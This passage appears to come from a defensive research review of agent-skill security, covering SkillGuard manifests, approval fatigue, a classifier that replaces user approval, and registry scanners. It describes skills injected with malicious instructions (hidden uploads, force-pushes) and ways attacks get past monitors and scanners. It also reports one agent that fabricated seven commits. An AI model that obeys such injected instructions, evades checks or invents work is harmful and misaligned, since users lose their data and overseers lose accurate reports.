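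Research on other kinds of approval suggests the same but is harder to interpret. *Habituation at the Gate* (2026) found that reviewers approved a larger share of agent-written code over time. For GitHub Copilot, the approval rate rose by 9.1 percentage points. The reviewers may have become less careful, or the code may have improved. *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data showing that experienced Claude Code users more often turned on automatic approval and more often interrupted the agent. Some of them may have moved from approving each action to watching the work as a whole.

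*Let the Agent Do It?* concludes from interviews and a survey that people may keep approving actions out of habit, fatigue or time pressure rather than growing trust. This is another reason not to promote a skill on its approval record alone.

#### Remembering an answer

SkillGuard reduces repeated prompts by offering three choices: allow once, allow for this session, or deny. If the developer ran the release-notes skill ten times in one session and chose "allow for this session" at each prompt, they would see two prompts instead of 20. Ten runs in ten separate sessions would still cause 20 prompts.

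A session approval keeps the constraints of the original permission entry but can't add any. SkillGuard's network permissions don't distinguish between hosts, so approving a post to api.example.com for the session also allows posts to other servers. An undeclared action has no entry to copy constraints from, so a runtime that lets users approve such actions should offer only "allow once".

Pan and colleagues did not test how people use these choices. In their experiments, they automatically approved every request that the manifest had declared.

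#### Replacing the person with a classifier

In August 2026, Anthropic made auto mode the default for new Claude Code sessions on most individual and team plans. In this mode, another model, called a classifier, reviews risky calls in place of the user. In a test of 1,053 dangerous commands, the classifier blocked 89%. An earlier version missed 17% of a small set of 52 real cases in which Claude had gone beyond its instructions, and wrongly blocked 0.4% of ordinary calls.

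The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the output of its tools. This makes it harder for a malicious skill to mislead the classifier about whether an action is safe, but it also gives the classifier less information about the skill. If the agent writes a script and then runs it, the earlier tool call contains the script's code. But because publish.py comes with the skill, the classifier may receive only the command that starts it. The operator still needs to limit which files the script can open and where it can send them.

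## Evidence on whether permission and trust metadata reduce harm

A permission manifest should stop a skill from taking actions it didn't declare. Pan and colleagues tested this by attacking three coding agents with and without SkillGuard's checks. The checks cut successful attacks by almost half, from 108 to 58 in 300 runs. This is encouraging, but the experiment covers a narrower situation than installing a stranger's skill from a public registry.

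### SkillGuard's results

The attacks came from the public benchmark in *Skill-Inject* (Schmotz, Beurer-Kellner and colleagues, 2026), which adds harmful instructions to ordinary skills. Some of these instructions blend into the skill's normal work, while others are obvious. In the document-editing skill, the planted file_backup.py step is a blended attack, while the obvious attack runs a script that downloads and executes code from the internet.

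Pan and colleagues report using 50 skills, each in a safe version and with both kinds of attack. The benchmark contains only 23 different skills, so the 50 are probably combinations of a skill and a task, and the manifests were less varied than those of 50 different skills would be.

In the table, each cell gives the count without SkillGuard, then the count with it.

| Agent and model | Blended attacks that succeeded | Obvious attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
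|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini CLI, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 39 → 27 of 50 | 28 → 18 of 50 | 39 → 39 of 42 |
| Codex CLI, GPT-5.4-mini | 12 → 3 of 50 | 24 → 7 of 50 | 40 → 32 of 41 |
| Claude Code, Claude Haiku 4.5 | 2 → 1 of 50 | 3 → 2 of 50 | 29 → 29 of 41 |
| Total | 53 → 31 of 150 | 55 → 27 of 150 | 108 → 100 of 124 |

The success rate fell from 35.3% to 20.7% for blended attacks and from 36.7% to 18.0% for obvious ones. If the runs were independent, a rough 95% interval for the blended-attack drop would be 5 to 25 percentage points. The interval should probably be wider, because all three agents faced the same 50 cases.

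Another model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, judged each run from the transcript, the commands and the files the agent produced. The researchers ran this judge twice to reduce random errors, but a model can make the same mistake both times.

The choice of agent mattered more than the manifest. Claude Code without SkillGuard carried out two blended attacks, while Gemini CLI with SkillGuard carried out 27. Pan and colleagues attribute Claude Code's low count both to its refusing suspicious instructions or stopping to ask more often, and to its being worse at completing complicated tasks, including attacks.

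Gemini CLI gives the best idea of what the manifest contributes by itself, because its model resisted few attacks. SkillGuard reduced successful blended attacks there by 12 out of 39, just under a third.

The protection was much stronger on Codex CLI, but task completion fell from 98% to 78%. Pan and colleagues call this a slight decrease, yet the agent completed eight fewer tasks while carrying out nine fewer blended attacks. Some of those nine attacks may have failed only because the checks obstructed the agent's work in general.

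The task figures also come from skills that contained a blended attack, excluding cases where the attack was destructive. The experiment therefore doesn't show how often SkillGuard would break an unaltered skill.

#### Tokens and time

Token use rose by an average of 24.7%, but the increase varied widely between agents. It was 7.1% on Claude Code and 23.9% on Codex CLI. If the average gives the three agents equal weight, the increase on Gemini CLI was about 43%.

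With SkillGuard, the average run on Codex CLI rose from 190 to 365 seconds. On Gemini CLI it rose from 258 to 343 seconds, an increase of 33%, although the paper reports 42.3%. On Claude Code it fell from 338 to 193 seconds, but a harmless skill is unlikely to bring that saving because it contains no attack for SkillGuard to cut short.

One case closely resembles the release-notes skill. The user asked the agent to summarize recent commits in CHANGELOG.md, but the project had no git history. An injected instruction told the agent to create a repository and force-push it to a remote server. Without SkillGuard, the agent invented seven commits, wrote a changelog about them and took 1,184 seconds. With SkillGuard, it reported that the history was missing and finished in 80 seconds.

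Pan and colleagues credit the manifest with keeping the agent on course, but they don't report a blocked action in this run. The agent may simply have behaved better on that attempt.

### Why attacks still succeeded

In their error analysis, Pan and colleagues found that the attacks that got past SkillGuard typically either reused a permission the skill needed anyway, like the forwarded inbox, or caused harm through content, like the reworded document.

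More precise permissions would not prevent harmful content. For example, a planted instruction could make the release-notes skill omit a security fix from the changelog, and every call would still match the manifest. The paper doesn't break down the 58 successful attacks by kind, so readers can't use it to estimate how much a more precise permission vocabulary would help.

All three agents used the same manifests, so the 27 blended attacks that succeeded on Gemini CLI show that more than half could get through with the checks on. Codex CLI carried out only three of the blended attacks. The rest of Codex CLI's protection came from the model, or from SkillGuard interrupting work that the attack depended on.

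### An honest manifest and a user who always agrees

Two of the researchers independently wrote the manifests after reading the safe version of each skill, which they could also run. They agreed closely (Cohen's kappa of 0.91). SkillGuard then enforced these manifests while the agent used the altered skill.

The experiment therefore tests what happens when someone alters an honestly declared skill but can't alter its declaration. This does occur. An agent might edit its own copy of a skill after reading a malicious web page, or an attacker might tamper with a download while the operator keeps the reviewed manifest.

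SkillGuard could block file_backup.py only because the honest manifest didn't list permission to post to the web. A malicious publisher who planned the upload from the start would list that permission and describe it as a backup feature. SkillGuard automatically approved every declared request in this experiment, so the upload would have gone ahead.

Pan and colleagues argue that automatic approval makes their results a lower bound on the protection, because a real user might deny some suspicious requests. That is correct for declared requests, but the experiment blocked undeclared actions, whereas SkillGuard's design also describes asking the user about them. If users can approve these actions, some attacks that failed in the experiment would succeed in practice, so the lower bound holds only for a runtime that always refuses them. Users who deny more requests would also stop some legitimate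 work, so task completion could be lower than the table shows.

Yan (2026) provides some evidence about how people would decide what an agent may do. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, 113 people without software backgrounds supervised an agent through a simulated day. The agent attempted 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. One group approved each action, and another left the decisions to a model. The third first set rules of "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending or publishing, deleting, and reading private information.

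The group with rules blocked a smaller share of the excessive actions than either of the others, by 20 percentage points compared with approving each action (95% interval 8 to 32) and 14.5 points compared with the model. Participants had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions came back to them during the day, and they often said yes. A person had approved 133 of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group. Those 133 were about 54% of all the excessive actions the group faced.

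SkillGuard's `confirm` setting works like "ask", so it has the same weakness. The comparison isn't exact because Yan's participants weren't developers, had nothing real at stake and faced an overeager agent rather than a malicious skill. Still, the result makes it hard to assume users would catch much of what the manifest lets through.

### What one registry knows about its skills

A runtime can enforce declarations only if publishers write them. In *After the Party* (September 2026), Xiong and Zhang reported how much information ClawHub, OpenClaw's marketplace, has about its skills. They crawled the registry on 22 June and 14 July and reconstructed its March state from an archive and later records. Listings almost doubled between March and June, from 33,399 to 65,175.

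| Information about the skill | Share of listings in June |
|---|---|
| Owner | 99.8% |
| Status from at least one automated check | 99.5% |
| More than one version | 41.3% |
| Moderation record | 35.2% |
| At least one comment | 1.7% |
| Neither a star nor a comment | 77.9% |

The registry therefore identifies an owner for almost every skill, but shows little sign that outsiders have looked at most of them. Even a star or comment wouldn't prove that someone had read the scripts.

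Xiong and Zhang also searched the text of 64,324 readable skills for signs of 12 sensitive capabilities. They found at least one in 85% of the skills, most often shell commands (58%) or network access (57%). The share of skills that actually use these capabilities is probably lower, because the detector relies on text patterns such as web addresses and blocks of shell code. A skill that only links to its documentation might count as using the network. Nobody has yet checked the detector's accuracy.

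Only 450 of the detector's 153,986 matches came from fields where publishers had declared a capability. The detector may miss some relevant fields, since Pandey and colleagues found `allowed-tools` in about one in eight of the listings they scanned. Even so, a runtime that relied on declarations would have very little to enforce on ClawHub today.

Popularity is a poor substitute for trust metadata. Xiong and Zhang found that none of seven simple features, including downloads, stars, number of versions and presence of scripts, consistently predicted whether a skill would still be listed at a later date. Skills with more downloads were less likely to remain listed in the March data but more likely to in the June data.

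Staying listed is an imperfect measure of safety, since publishers also delete harmless skills. Still, the reversal is a reason for caution about formulas such as SkillFortify's, which uses downloads and age as signs of trust. Weights that suit a registry in one quarter may be wrong in the next, especially when the registry is doubling in size.

### What a "scanned" label is worth

ClawHub shows results from three scanners: one based on a language model, one that looks for dangerous patterns in code, and VirusTotal. In Xiong and Zhang's June data, all three gave a usable result for 61,990 skills, and their results differed for 23,702 (38%). At least one scanner flagged 24,148 of the skills, but all three flagged only 446.

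*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) found a similar pattern in a snapshot of 67,453 skills from 31 May. Of the 35,600 skills flagged by at least one of three scanners, 81.9% were flagged by only one. The researchers work for the OpenClaw Foundation and for NVIDIA, which makes SkillSpector, one of the scanners, so they had no obvious reason to exaggerate the disagreement.

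They say this is because VirusTotal looks for known malware in a skill's files, whereas SkillSpector checks whether the skill's instructions and requested access are risky. Of the 206 skills that the registry classified as malicious, VirusTotal had flagged 150 and SkillSpector only 14. But of the 25,504 classified as suspicious, SkillSpector flagged 75% and VirusTotal 13%.

These comparisons can't show which scanner was right, because the registry's verdict also comes from a language model, and that model's input includes the scanners' results.

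The verdicts also mean less than their names suggest. "Suspicious", which covers 38% of the skills, means that someone should review the skill before trusting it. A Roku TV remote-control skill by a known OpenClaw maintainer got this verdict because it didn't properly disclose some of the ways it could receive commands. A third of the "clean" skills had a warning from SkillSpector, so "clean" doesn't mean low-risk. One of them openly uses an existing login to copy the user's meeting notes to local files, which may be what the user wants but is still sensitive access.

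Xiong and Zhang checked how often the scanners are right by having two people with security experience review 180 skills without seeing the scan results. The reviewers flagged a skill if it raised a definite concern that deserved human attention, then resolved disagreements by discussion.

| Scanner | Its flags that the reviewers agreed with | Skills of concern that it flagged | Other skills that it correctly passed |
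|---|---|---|---|
| Language model | 67% | 61% | 81% |
| Code patterns | 75% | 22% | 95% |
| VirusTotal | 51% | 25% | 85% |

The reviewers would have flagged about 24% of the skills that no scanner flagged. This standard is a strict one for VirusTotal, which looks for malware rather than every reason to be careful. The sample came from only 276 skills whose files still exactly matched a March archive, so the percentages may not apply to newer or frequently updated skills.

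Attackers who know that a registry scans its skills can evade detection better than these ordinary skills did. Help Net Security's *Malicious AI agent skills can slip past the scanners* reports that disguised malicious skills often pass the scanners that check them at installation.

A "scanned" label is therefore weak evidence of safety, and a runtime shouldn't skip any approval prompts because of it. To be useful, the label has to include the scanner and its version, the date, the hash of the files and the result. Without the result, "scanned" could describe a skill that failed. A runtime can still hold a skill for review if the scan gives a warning, just as it can accept a publisher's own request for caution.

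### Adding checks on meaning

Badhe and Tiwari (2026), in *Agent Skill Security*, tested several defences in July 2026. They created malicious variants from 327 harmless skills. Some variants had missing signatures, altered files or old version numbers. Others had valid packaging but requested unnecessary permissions, had misleading descriptions or contained hidden instructions.

| Check before admission | Malicious skills admitted | Harmless skills rejected |
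|---|---|---|
| Rules for signatures, hashes, versions, permissions and code patterns | 52.9% | 0% |
| Language model comparing description, permissions and instructions | 42.9% | 20% |
| Both | 7.9% | 20% |

The checks complement each other because a signature check can detect an altered file but not a misleading description, and about half of the attack types were of each kind. But malicious skills are so rare that most of the skills rejected by the combined checks would be harmless. Suppose a registry receives 100,000 skills, of which 300 are malicious, close to the share with a malicious verdict on ClawHub. With the combined checks' error rates, the registry would reject 276 of the malicious skills and almost 20,000 harmless ones. A reviewer would have to examine about 73 rejected skills to find one attack.

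Checking updates had a similar drawback. The defence caught 92.5% of malicious updates but also stopped 37% of legitimate ones, often because a publisher had reorganised the instructions.

In another of their tests, a model had to choose one of five skills for a task, based on each skill's description and declared permissions. When the malicious skill carried an invented endorsement such as "Official Skill", the model chose it 45.6% of the time, compared with 20% for a random choice. Removing such claims and checking the descriptions reduced this to 8.7%. When the malicious skill hid sensitive permissions instead, the model chose it 11.4% of the time, and 5.7% after the checks. A runtime should therefore remove publishers' trust claims before the model sees them, and ignore them in its own decisions.

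A runtime monitor reduced the attack success rate from 100% to 23%. The 100% rate was largely to be expected because the comparison system had no monitor. Some attacks still succeeded because the agent paraphrased sensitive text and the monitor could no longer recognise it.

All these figures warrant caution. In one place the preprint names Gemini 3.1 Pro as the model that chose the skills, and in another it names Gemini 1.5 Flash. The 20.0% rejection rate can't be a share of all 327 harmless skills, so that test must have used a smaller sample. The results are weaker evidence of how well a real registry would perform than of different checks catching different attacks.

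### Keeping the signals separate

Xiong and Zhang argue against merging such evidence into one trust score. In their view, metadata helps people find a skill and its owner, a review assesses the files, the runtime's policy limits what the skill can do, and activity logs show what it did. A good result on one of these can't replace the others. For example, a skill can have a complete listing without anyone having reviewed it, and scanners can agree and still be wrong.

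Their data gives this argument some practical support. A score that rewarded skills for having an owner and an automated check would give almost every skill on ClawHub full marks. Rewarding comments would separate fewer than 2% of skills from the rest, and publishers could then write comments to raise their scores. A score also has to handle missing information. Xiong and Zhang couldn't properly assess 851 skills, for reasons such as missing or badly formatted instructions. Counting these as having no risky permissions would make a broken file look safer than a readable one.

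Koc and colleagues reach the same conclusion from scanner results. If ClawHub had averaged these results, many of the 206 skills with a malicious verdict would have looked fairly safe, because SkillSpector reported no issues in 192 of them.

Neither study tested whether people make better decisions when they see the signals separately. A user who has to interpret an owner, three scan results and a review date may ignore all of them. This is less of a problem for a runtime, which can check every signal each time.

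### The missing experiment

Nobody has yet tested how real users judge manifests written by adversarial publishers. Operators face this situation when they install a stranger's skill, and each existing study covers only part of it.

*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (2025) has the nearest design. It surveyed 205 people, two of whom were excluded for invalid answers, and asked each of them 20 questions about what data an agent might use. Five of the questions included data that the task didn't need. However, the participants were stating preferences in a survey, and no publisher was trying to make the unnecessary requests look reasonable.

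| Study | Who wrote the requests | Who decided on them |
|---|---|---|
| Pan and colleagues | Researchers, honestly, from the safe skills | Software that approved every declared request |
| Badhe and Tiwari | Researchers imitating dishonest publishers | Language models and fixed rules |
| Yan | Researchers scripting an overeager agent | People supervising a simulated day |
| *Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* | Researchers, with some unnecessary data | People answering a survey |

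A proper test would pay one group to write skills and manifests that get a harmful action past a second group. The second group would use these skills alongside harmless ones for ordinary work in a copy of a real project. Some users would see manifests that the runtime enforces, some would see manifests without enforcement, and some would have only the usual prompts. The researchers would count the harmful actions that went ahead and the legitimate tasks that failed, and measure the time users spent deciding.

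Researchers should also ask users afterwards what the agent did. The practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* cared about being able to work out what had happened, as well as whether an action was allowed. A user who approves an upload that steals a token can still replace the token if they notice soon enough.

The sessions would have to be long enough for people to get used to the prompts, because the testers in Anthropic's experiment were much less likely to refuse a dangerous command after 50 prompts than at the start. The dishonest publishers would also need several attempts, because on a real registry they can see which requests users accept and rewrite the manifest to match. A test with only one attempt would make manifests look more protective than they are.
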